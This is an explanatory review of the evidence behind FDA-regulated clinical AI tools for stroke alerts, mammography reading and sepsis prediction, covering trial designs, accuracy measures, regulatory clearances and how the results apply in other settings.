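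There is little direct evidence on how clinicians respond when the software doesn't flag a scan. *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow* found that the average time to a radiology report fell from 30.6 to 22 minutes after the introduction of RAPID LVO, RapidAI's rival product. Trainees became faster, but more senior radiologists did not. Trainees may have read the flagged scans first, as intended. They may also have spent less time on scans without a flag. An average for all scans can't distinguish between these explanations.

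The 2026 review *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion* concludes that software reading CT scans taken without dye should not be used to rule out a blockage. It warns that non-experts and staff working outside normal hours may be especially likely to rely too much on the output. The same people could benefit most from an alert, because they are the most likely to be slow to recognize a blockage.

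Another review, *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, reports false alarms in up to 20% to 30% of cases in routine use and warns that they may lead clinicians to stop responding promptly. The FDA counted a false alarm as a small loss of the specialist's time, which is reasonable for one alert but less reasonable when there are several every night.

A study could test the FDA's assumption directly by giving stroke teams a mix of scans, including some with a blockage the software missed, and measuring whether teams using the software took longer to act than teams without it. A simple usability test could show whether specialists know which arteries the software covers.

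### Whether treatment starts sooner

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on treatment times. It reports a randomized trial of Viz.ai's software at four stroke centers in the Houston area. The investigators switched on the alerts at one hospital after another, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. The staggered dates helped them separate the software's effect from the general trend toward faster stroke care.

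Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The median before the alerts was 100 minutes. The gain is valuable, but it is only about a fifth of the 51 minutes in the FDA's summary. The two studies covered different hospitals, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a smaller gain is plausible because an earlier alert doesn't shorten the time needed to prepare the patient and assemble the team, and at a major stroke center a specialist may be looking at the scan before the radiologist calls.

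Part of the gain may come from messaging rather than detection, because Viz.ai's phone app also lets the whole team exchange messages about a patient. *Workflow improvements from automated large vessel occlusion detection algorithms* (Ebirim, Le and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, found that each additional comment staff posted per patient was associated with a further reduction of 2.6 minutes (confidence interval 0.1 to 5.1), while the number of users made no clear difference. The trial included only four hospitals, and the teams that wrote more may also have been better organized in other ways. But if messaging matters this much, the alert's sensitivity and speed don't fully predict what a hospital will gain.

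Before-and-after studies mostly found faster treatment too, but they are less able to rule out the effects of other changes in care. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) studied 222 patients and reported faster treatment after one hospital adopted Viz LVO. A Viz.ai employee was a co-author. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* reported that, in 970 patients at a Swedish hospital, the median time from scan to thrombectomy fell from 47 to 35 minutes after the region introduced Brainomix's software. The RAPID LVO investigators, however, found no change in the time from arrival to treatment, even though radiologists reported sooner.

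The gains may be larger at small hospitals that have to transfer patients for thrombectomy, a group the Houston trial excluded. Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, studied 26 English hospitals that adopted Brainomix's software. Patients who needed a transfer left the first hospital after a median of 128 minutes when staff used the software and 192 minutes when they did not. The share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy rose from 2.3% to 4.6% at these hospitals and from 1.6% to 2.6% at other English hospitals, many of which also adopted AI software during the study.

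Staff did not use the software for every patient. The patients they used it for had more severe strokes and had been healthier beforehand, and both differences make thrombectomy more likely. The investigators adjusted for these differences but could not rule out others. Brainomix's software also helps clinicians interpret scans, so its results can't be attributed to notification alone.

The average time before transfer fell from 202 to 113 minutes at a small California hospital that adopted Viz.ai's platform, NeuroNews International reports in *Viz.ai highlights study demonstrating 44% reduction in interfacility stroke transfer times*. The hospital introduced standard transfer protocols and a partnership with a larger center at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the software. Large US hospitals have been the main adopters of stroke-detection AI, according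 to AuntMinnie, even though smaller ones may have more time to save.

### Whether patients do better

In the Houston trial, 42% of patients treated after the alerts began could live independently 90 days later, compared with 32% of those treated before. The odds ratio, adjusted for age and severity, was 1.3 (confidence interval 0.42 to 4.0), so the result is compatible with either a large benefit or considerable harm.

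Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But it is hard to see how treating patients 11 minutes earlier could prevent more than half of deaths. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues could not explain the fall, though they note that slightly fewer patients in the later group had blockages of the internal carotid artery, which are especially dangerous, or serious bleeding after treatment.

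Other results on outcomes conflict. In England, 47.1% of patients left hospital with little or no disability when staff had reviewed their scans with the software, compared with 45.6% of the rest. The same share of both groups died in hospital. In the RAPID LVO study, treated patients had milder symptoms at discharge before the hospital introduced the software than afterward, even with adjustment.

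The Houston trial also can't show whether patients are harmed when the software fails to send an alert. It enrolled only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it left out anyone whose blockage went unnoticed until it was too late to treat. To detect such harm, a trial would have to follow everyone scanned for a suspected stroke.

It would also have to be much larger. If faster treatment raised the share of thrombectomy patients who regain their independence from 35% to 38%, investigators would need about 4,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they randomized whole hospitals. Recruiting hospitals for the control group could be difficult now that the software is widely used. The Houston investigators were already reluctant to withhold it for long, partly because the FDA had authorized it and Medicare was paying hospitals extra to use it.

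## Software that helps read mammograms

Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen women without symptoms for cancer. Radiologists use it while reading the images, whereas stroke alerts such as ContaCT's are separate from the radiologist's reading. The FDA has cleared Transpara as an aid for radiologists. In a large Swedish trial, investigators also used its scores to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. A wrong score has different consequences in these two roles, so each needs a different kind of study.

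### The US indications

The FDA cleared the first version of Transpara in November 2018, and Innolitics' *K181704* reproduces ScreenPoint's summary of the device. Transpara is a "concurrent reading aid", so physicians interpreting screening mammograms can consult it at any time during the reading. It marks suspicious spots, rates how suspicious an area is when the radiologist clicks on it, and scores the whole examination from 1 to 10. ScreenPoint set the scale so that about a tenth of screening mammograms get each score. Under the indications for use, physicians should not base decisions about a patient on the software alone.

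ScreenPoint's predicate was OsteoDetect, software that finds wrist fractures. ScreenPoint argued that both products help a clinician locate and assess abnormalities without replacing the clinician's review, and that the differences in disease, images and patients raised no new questions of safety and effectiveness.

The special controls for this device type matter more than the predicate, because the predicate is a wrist-fracture program and its performance doesn't show how well another product finds breast cancer. The maker must report the software's standalone performance, including whether it puts its marks in the right place. The maker must also show that users detect or diagnose disease better with the software, which fits the FDA's general preference for testing aids together with their users. The readers in the study must have similar training and experience to the intended users.

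### How a reader study works

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is final but nonbinding guidance on applying this method to computer-assisted detection software, which points out possible abnormalities on medical images. The guidance formally excludes products that also assess how suspicious a finding is, such as Transpara, but ScreenPoint used the 2012 version to design its study.

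The usual design is a multi-reader, multi-case study. For software that radiologists consult while reading, it typically goes as follows:

1. Investigators collect past cases that the developers did not use to build the software. They usually enrich the set, which means including a much larger share of patients with the disease than a clinic would see.
2. They establish which patients have the disease, for instance from biopsies or follow-up. The clinicians who make this judgment should not also be readers.
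3. They recruit readers who resemble the intended users and train them on separate cases.
4. Each reader reads half the cases with the software and half without it.
5. At least four weeks later, when memories of the images should have faded, each reader reads the same cases with the two conditions swapped.
6. For every case, the reader makes a normal clinical decision, such as whether to recall a woman for more tests, and also gives a finer rating, for example from 1 to 100.
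7. Analysts use the ratings to draw ROC curves for each reader with and without the software, and average the change in the area under the curve (AUC).

With *R* readers, the main result is

change in AUC = (1/R) × Σ (AUC with software − AUC without software).

The FDA recommends a measure based on the ROC curve because sensitivity alone can mislead. A radiologist who recalls more women whenever the software marks something will catch more cancers and raise more false alarms, without getting better at telling women with cancer from women without it. That moves the radiologist along the same curve and leaves the area under it unchanged. The FDA also wants sensitivity and specificity at the threshold where radiologists act.

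The confidence interval has to account for the choice of both readers and cases. An obvious tumor is easy for every reader to spot, and a cautious radiologist is cautious about every case, so the readings are not independent.

Some products are meant for a second look after the radiologist has finished. Investigators can test these in one session by showing the output immediately after the unaided reading. This is quicker, but the FDA warns that readers may put less effort into the first reading because they expect a second, which would exaggerate the software's benefit.

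### The study behind the first clearance

ScreenPoint paid for a study in which 14 US radiologists read 240 mammograms. Of these, 100 showed cancer, 100 were normal, and 40 had led radiologists to recall women who did not have cancer.

Enriching the sample with cancers made the study feasible. Radiologists later found five cancers per 1,000 women in the Swedish trial's control group. At that rate, investigators would have needed about 20,000 mammograms to obtain 100 cancers. Having each of the 14 radiologists read every mammogram twice would have required 560,000 readings, compared with 6,720 in the actual study.

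| | Without Transpara | With Transpara |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.866 | 0.886 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 86% |
| Specificity | 77% | 79% |
| Time per case | 146 seconds | 149 seconds |

The AUC, the probability of rating a random mammogram with cancer above one without it, rose from 0.866 to 0.886 (a difference of 0.020, 95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.030). It rose for 12 of the 14 radiologists. The gain in specificity could be due to chance.

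The software also misled some radiologists. In 32 cases, at least three radiologists gave different assessments with and without the software. More of them were right with it in 23 of those cases, and fewer were right in the other nine. Five radiologists would have recalled one healthy woman when using the software, compared with only one when reading without it.

The software alone had an AUC of 0.887, about the same as the radiologists who used it. The study did not test what would happen if a screening program gave the software some of the radiologists' work.

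### What an enriched case set cannot show

In this study, 42% of the mammograms showed cancer. When radiologists used the software, about three in four of their positive results were correct. If six in every 1,000 women had cancer, only about one in 40 positive results would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

Even the US study's specificity doesn't apply to screening. Its radiologists had a specificity of 79%, compared with 98.5% for those in the Swedish trial. The US study included 40 cases that a radiologist had already misread, and its readers knew that the set contained many cancers. Readers who expect more disease may interpret images differently, which the FDA calls context bias. Readers in such studies also know that no patient's care depends on their answers.

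These problems affect the absolute figures more than the comparison between the two conditions, because the same radiologists read the same cases both times. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the software helps a radiologist interpret a mammogram. It can't show how the software would affect the detection of cancers that screening misses, because screening had found all the cancers in the set. It also can't show how radiologists behave after months of use, when they may have learned to ignore false marks or stopped looking carefully at areas the software hasn't marked.

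The FDA accepts an enriched reader study as a "possible surrogate for a field test," since a test in ordinary practice may need too many patients when a disease is rare. It also accepts "stress tests," which include a higher proportion of difficult cases. If the software helps most with difficult cases, a stress test will make the average benefit look larger than it is in ordinary practice.

### Why later versions needed less evidence

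ScreenPoint did not repeat the reader study for version 1.5.0 and relied on the study of version 1.3.0, according to Innolitics. It ran a new study when it added tomosynthesis, a type of mammography that produces a stack of thin slices instead of one flat image. Innolitics' *K193229* reports that 18 radiologists read 240 of these examinations and that their AUC rose from 0.833 to 0.863.

When only the algorithm changed, ScreenPoint compared the new version's standalone performance with the old one's. On ordinary mammograms, version 1.7.0 had an AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.929 for version 1.6.0 (Innolitics). Innolitics' *K221347* shows similar evidence for version 1.7.2, which followed in 2022. For version 2.1.0, which the FDA (2024) cleared in November 2024, the company tested the software on 10,207 examinations, 1,350 of them with cancer, and again found that it performed better than the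 predicate. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists another clearance of version 2.1.0 in August 2026.

This approach assumes that radiologists gain at least as much from more accurate marks as they did from the old ones. That is plausible as long as the software's role stays the same, but nobody tested it in these later submissions. Radiologists might trust a better product more and check its results less.

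The FDA also discourages companies from testing successive versions of their software on the same mammograms. If a company reuses cases, the agency suggests drawing them at random from a growing database, limiting how often each case is used, and withholding individual results from the developers.

### Using the score to assign one reader or two

In European screening programs, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. This catches some cancers that one reader would miss, but it takes twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish trial, MASAI, tested whether Transpara could make most second readings unnecessary. Public bodies and cancer charities funded the trial.

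*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 105,934 women aged 40 to 80 took part at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara 1.7.0. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

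In the software group, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to display only at the end of their own reading. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. When the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

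The first five rows below come from Hernström and colleagues. The others come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026).

| | With Transpara | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
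| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a trial, radiologists found 29% more cancers with the software (confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings, with almost no increase in false positives. The trial tested the whole procedure, so it can't separate the effects of the marks, knowing the score, and assigning second readers by risk.

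The radiologists rejected most of the software's warnings, recalling only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group. The increase in detection had been about 20% in the first 80,000 women, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become better at using the software, or trusted it more, as the trial went on. A laboratory study with two reading sessions could hardly detect such a change.

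### Why the trial counted interval cancers

Only women whom radiologists recall have further tests, so on the day of screening nobody knows how many cancers they missed. Some of the missed cancers are found later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative result and before the next round of screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

MASAI used the interval cancer rate as its main outcome because detecting more cancers does not necessarily benefit patients. Some tumors grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding them leads to needless treatment, a problem known as overdiagnosis. If the software finds cancers that would have caused harm, fewer women should develop symptoms in the following two years. Deaths from breast cancer would be a more direct measure, but tracking them would have taken much longer.

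Interval cancers also show why the rise in sensitivity needs careful reading. The published rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without it, and the trial's sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found:

with Transpara: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

with double reading: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%.

If the software group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement would therefore have appeared even if the extra detections had prevented no interval cancers.

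The types of cancer are partly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small and without spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet grown into surrounding tissue, and none of the increase was in the lowest-grade form of the most common type. However, the lowest-grade invasive cancers, which tend to grow slowly, rose from 67 to 100, and some of those may be overdiagnosed. Results from the next screening round would help, because detecting dangerous cancers earlier should leave fewer advanced ones to find.

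No reading procedure can prevent all interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found no sign of cancer in 69% of them, even in hindsight.

### What non-inferiority means

Because the software saves so much work, a screening program might adopt it even if it found no more cancers. MASAI was therefore a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was 20%, so the upper limit of the confidence interval for the ratio of the interval cancer rate with the software to the rate with double reading had to be below 1.20. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35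 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

The measured ratio was 0.88. With 82 and 93 cases, its 95% confidence interval is approximately

0.88 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)), or 0.65 to 1.18.

The trial narrowly passed. By the same calculation, two more interval cancers in the software group would have raised the upper limit to 1.21. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that the software reduces interval cancers.

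A 20% margin is hard to meet for an event this rare. If the two procedures were equal, a trial with this many interval cancers would pass less than a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of passing would require about 270,000 women in each group. MASAI passed because the software group had fewer interval cancers, which may reflect a real benefit, luck or both.

### Using the results in another role or country

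The US reader study compared a single radiologist using the software with a single radiologist working without it. It did not test removing a second reader, so it could not have justified the Swedish procedure. The US indications don't mention assigning readers by score. In Europe, ScreenPoint Medical (2025) says its certification covers uses besides decision support.

The software can also serve as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's results. Mammograms that the software scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them.

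| Role | What a wrongly low score can do | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Aid for one radiologist | Make the radiologist less careful | One radiologist with and without the software |
| Choosing one or two readers | Also remove the second reader | The new procedure and double reading, with follow-up for interval cancers |
| Independent third reader | Nothing, if the radiologists don't see it | Cancers and recalls with and without the third reader |

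MASAI's results are also hard to apply in countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The trial had no group in which one radiologist read without the software, so it didn't measure how much Transpara helps a single reader. If two readers find more cancers than one, the software could help more in these countries than in Sweden. But MASAI didn't show that one radiologist with the software is as good as two, because two radiologists still read the highest-risk mammograms, which probably include most of the cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, version 1.7 gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening.

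The saving in work would also disappear at a clinic with one reader per mammogram. In MASAI, 7.2% of mammograms in the software group had a score of 10. If the clinic copied the procedure, it would have to add a second reading for those women, and it would have no existing second readings to drop.

The effect on false alarms may also differ. Swedish radiologists recall few women, and most of the radiologists in the trial read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. In a Spanish study cited by Hernström and colleagues, recalls of women with ordinary mammograms rose from 6.2% to 6.6% with AI-supported double reading, while cancer detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000. That study compared these women with earlier patients instead of randomizing them. MASAI also used mammography machines from one manufacturer and did not record race or ethnicity, which could make its results harder to justify as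 foreign data in a US application.

Results also depend on the software version. In the Norwegian comparison, the newer version, 2.1, gave the top score to a larger share of screen-detected cancers (93.5%), so fewer of them would go to a single reader. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version may therefore make it safer to assign readers by score without finding more of the cancers that radiologists miss.

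US radiologists can already use the score to decide how much attention to give a mammogram. According to the summary for version 2.1.0, users may consult the software before, during or after their own reading, and it can sort examinations into low, intermediate and elevated risk. In the 2018 reader study, radiologists spent 11% less time on mammograms with scores of 1 to 5 when they had the software. Spending less time on low-scoring mammograms may be sensible, but if a radiologist overlooks a cancer in one, there is usually no second reader to catch it.

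Investigators could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning women to have their mammograms read by one radiologist with the software or one without it. The trial would need about 45,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, and many more to give a reliable answer on interval cancers.

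## Software that predicts sepsis

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. It puts about 1.7 million US adults in hospital each year, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). Two AI products are meant to help doctors recognize sepsis sooner. The Epic Sepsis Model runs inside Epic Systems' patient-record software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA authorization. Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the Chicago company Prenosis, went through De Novo review and in April 2024 became the first FDA-authorized AI tool for sepsis.

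Software that predicts sepsis is harder to evaluate than software that detects breast cancer, because no biopsy can confirm sepsis. Doctors infer it from signs of infection and failing organs, and it has several official definitions. Doctors also start treatment while the software is still producing scores, which affects what an accuracy figure means.

### The first Epic model

Epic released the first version in 2018. It calculated a new score every 15 minutes without a doctor's order, using logistic regression, a formula that weights and combines facts from the patient's record. Each hospital chose the score at which staff received an alert.

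In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested this version on 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the patients' 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), far below the performance Epic had reported and not much better than chance.

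At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Its sensitivity was therefore 33% and its positive predictive value 12%, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Even the correct alerts added little, because 660 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged received timely antibiotics. An alert might have helped the other 183, who accounted for one in 38 flagged stays.

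Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the Michigan investigators said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the codes are imprecise and don't capture what matters to patients.

These results are partly out of date because Epic released a new version in 2022, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the old version in August 2025.

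### How treatment distorts measured accuracy

The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspected sepsis at noon and ordered antibiotics, the model's score might rise at 12:15. If the patient then met the formal criteria for sepsis at 3 p.m., a study would count this as almost three hours' warning, although the score rose only because the doctor already suspected sepsis.

Investigators can check for this by discarding every score produced after the doctor acted. Dutta and colleagues report that when Kamran and colleagues did so for the first Epic model in 2024, its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

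Treatment can also make a good predictor seem inaccurate. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient's organs never fail, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record.

The definition of sepsis also makes the software's accuracy hard to measure. Many studies use the Sepsis-3 definition, which they apply to hospital records by looking for failing organs in patients who had both antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for microbes. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected will have had neither, so the study counts a correct warning as an error. Alerts may also lead doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, so more flagged patients meet the definition and the model appears more accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, say there is no standard solution to the problem of software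 changing clinicians' behavior. A silent study, in which staff don't see the scores, removes the effect of the alerts but not the effect of ordinary treatment.

### The second Epic model

The 2022 version combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had each retrained it. To compare the systems, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

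| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC using only scores from before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before clinicians acted, in correctly flagged cases | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
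| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the investigators used only scores from before a clinician ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis).

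The last row of the table weakens the result. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the investigators left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour. Counting these patients as missed lowers sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. Some of them may have been so obviously ill that they needed no alert, but a hospital that expects the software to catch 60% of its cases would find that it catches fewer.

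Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that measure, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently in 198,494 visits at the Mass General Brigham hospitals and scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis.

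| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value at the best-balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A maker could honestly advertise any of the three AUCs. The choice of patients matters just as much. About two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Few of them had sepsis, and ranking them below the very sick raises a model's AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75.

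Dutta and colleagues conclude that the new version did not perform significantly worse when they removed scores from after treatment began. This holds when antibiotics or blood cultures mark the start of treatment, but when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The reason for the drop is unclear, because another measure, which summarizes precision across thresholds, improved at the same time.

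Neither study tested whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that the Epic model improves outcomes. It reported 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis after alerts began. However, it relied on billing codes, and greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases.

### A test that doctors order

FDA (2024) authorized Sepsis ImmunoScore only for patients in the emergency department or hospital whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. The software uses up to 22 facts about a patient, including vital signs and blood test results, to estimate the risk that the patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. Doctors should not determine this risk from the software's estimate alone.

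Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, which reproduces the FDA's summary, adds that the product is not an alert system. A doctor orders it once, like a laboratory test, and gets one result. The Epic model screens everyone in the hospital for the few who have sepsis, while ImmunoScore assesses patients a doctor is already worried about. Its AUC of 0.81 therefore can't be compared directly with the Epic model's 0.89 in Boston, where most patients were easy to rule out.

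The result is a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk bands. Prenosis fixed the boundaries before the validation study:

- The line between low and medium, at 12.2, lets half of the patients without sepsis score above it. Prenosis chose that share to match how many such patients already receive antibiotics within three hours of a blood culture.
- The line between medium and high, at 30.6, balances sensitivity and specificity.
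- The line between high and very high, at 87.2, separates the top 5% of patients by risk.

The label warns that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis. To interpret a score, users need to know what happened to patients in each score band.

### Why each band has its own likelihood ratio

In the validation study, panels of three physicians reviewed the charts without seeing the scores, and the majority decided who had sepsis. The results cover 698 patients at three hospitals, 151 of whom had sepsis within 24 hours.

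| Band | Patients | Had sepsis | Likelihood ratio (95% confidence interval) | Intensive care within 24 hours | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 (3.0%) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.23) | 4.7% | 0% |
| Medium | 157 | 20 (12.7%) | 0.53 (0.34 to 0.82) | 12.7% | 1.9% |
| High | 276 | 101 (36.6%) | 2.09 (1.77 to 2.47) | 25.7% | 8.7% |
| Very high | 33 | 23 (69.7%) | 8.33 (4.05 to 17.12) | 54.5% | 18.2% |

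The likelihood ratio, which shows how much a result multiplies the odds of disease, works for bands as well as for positive and negative results:

likelihood ratio of a band = share of patients with sepsis who fall in it / share of patients without sepsis who fall in it.

For the very high band, that is (23/151) / (10/547), or 8.33.

A single cutoff would hide much of this information. If Prenosis had called the top two bands positive and the others negative, sensitivity would have been 82%, specificity 66%, and the likelihood ratio of a positive result 2.4. A doctor would then have drawn the same conclusion from a score of 31 as from a score of 95.

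Doctors can also apply the ratios to their own estimate of a patient's risk. If a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of sepsis, a very high result raises it to 48% and a low result reduces it to about 1%. If the doctor's estimate is 50%, a low result still leaves a 10% chance, which is too high to dismiss. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, therefore suggest using the low band to rule out sepsis only in patients at low to moderate clinical risk.

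This arithmetic assumes that the score adds new information. But the doctor may already suspect sepsis because of the same fast breathing and low blood pressure that raised the score, in which case multiplying the odds counts that evidence twice.

Outcomes in each band provide a check that depends less on the definition of sepsis, because physicians can agree on whether a patient died even if they disagree about whether an infection caused the patient's kidney failure. Deaths, use of intensive care and length of stay all rose from each band to the next. Use of mechanical ventilation also rose, but the differences were too uncertain to meet the study's goal.

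The FDA was concerned about the seven patients with sepsis in the low band, because a low score could delay treatment. It was somewhat reassured that none of them died and only one went to intensive care. With only seven patients, though, the upper limit of the confidence interval for the death rate is about 35%. These patients also received ordinary care, in which doctors didn't use the score, so their outcomes don't show what would happen if a low score led a doctor to withhold antibiotics.

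### How strong is the ImmunoScore evidence?

Of the 151 patients with sepsis in the study, 99 already had it when the software produced its result, so much of what the study measured was detection rather than prediction. Bhargava and colleagues report an AUC of 0.84 for detecting existing sepsis and 0.76 (confidence interval 0.68 to 0.84) for predicting later cases. The FDA accepted a combined endpoint because treatment is similar for both groups.

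The FDA also had Prenosis reorganize its study so that the final test used three hospitals that had not supplied training data. The agency's summary describes these hospitals as also independent of the tuning sites, but its table shows that two of them supplied 180 of the 366 patients used for tuning. The final test may have used different patients, but Prenosis had already checked the software partly on records from those two hospitals.

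The physicians who first judged each case worked at the hospital that had treated the patient, which the FDA advises against. Prenosis then had physicians from other hospitals review 70 of the cases, and they agreed with the original decision in 68.

NEWS, a simpler score based on routine observations, might do nearly as well as ImmunoScore for some purposes. Watson, Updike and López-Espina, who work for Prenosis, found that ImmunoScore predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.72 for NEWS. The AUCs for predicting admission to intensive care were closer, at 0.74 and 0.70. No published trial has shown that doctors treat patients sooner or better with ImmunoScore.

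The special controls for this device type are stricter than those for the retinal and stroke software. Makers must test how the software handles missing or inaccurate inputs, and show that a higher score always means a higher risk. They must also monitor performance after the device goes on sale and tell users about its current performance. No such rule required Epic to publish its model's results, so hospitals depended on outside researchers or their own tests.

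Authorization also has a drawback. Bhargava and colleagues note that Prenosis may not adjust ImmunoScore to local patients, while hospitals can retrain the Epic model. But retraining gives each hospital a slightly different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

### Four conditions for escaping review

Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and other law firms' summaries explain, a function has to meet all four of these conditions:

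1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, about the patient or in general.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

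A model that meets all of the statute's conditions is exempt, and one that fails any of them is a device, regardless of how accurate it is.

In September 2022, the FDA issued guidance explaining how it interprets the conditions. It revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued the revision on January 29. Both versions are final but not binding. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the 2022 text with the January 6 revision.

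| Feature | 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score for a specific disease | Fails the third condition, so it is a device | The FDA dropped this statement and will not enforce device rules for some risk scores |
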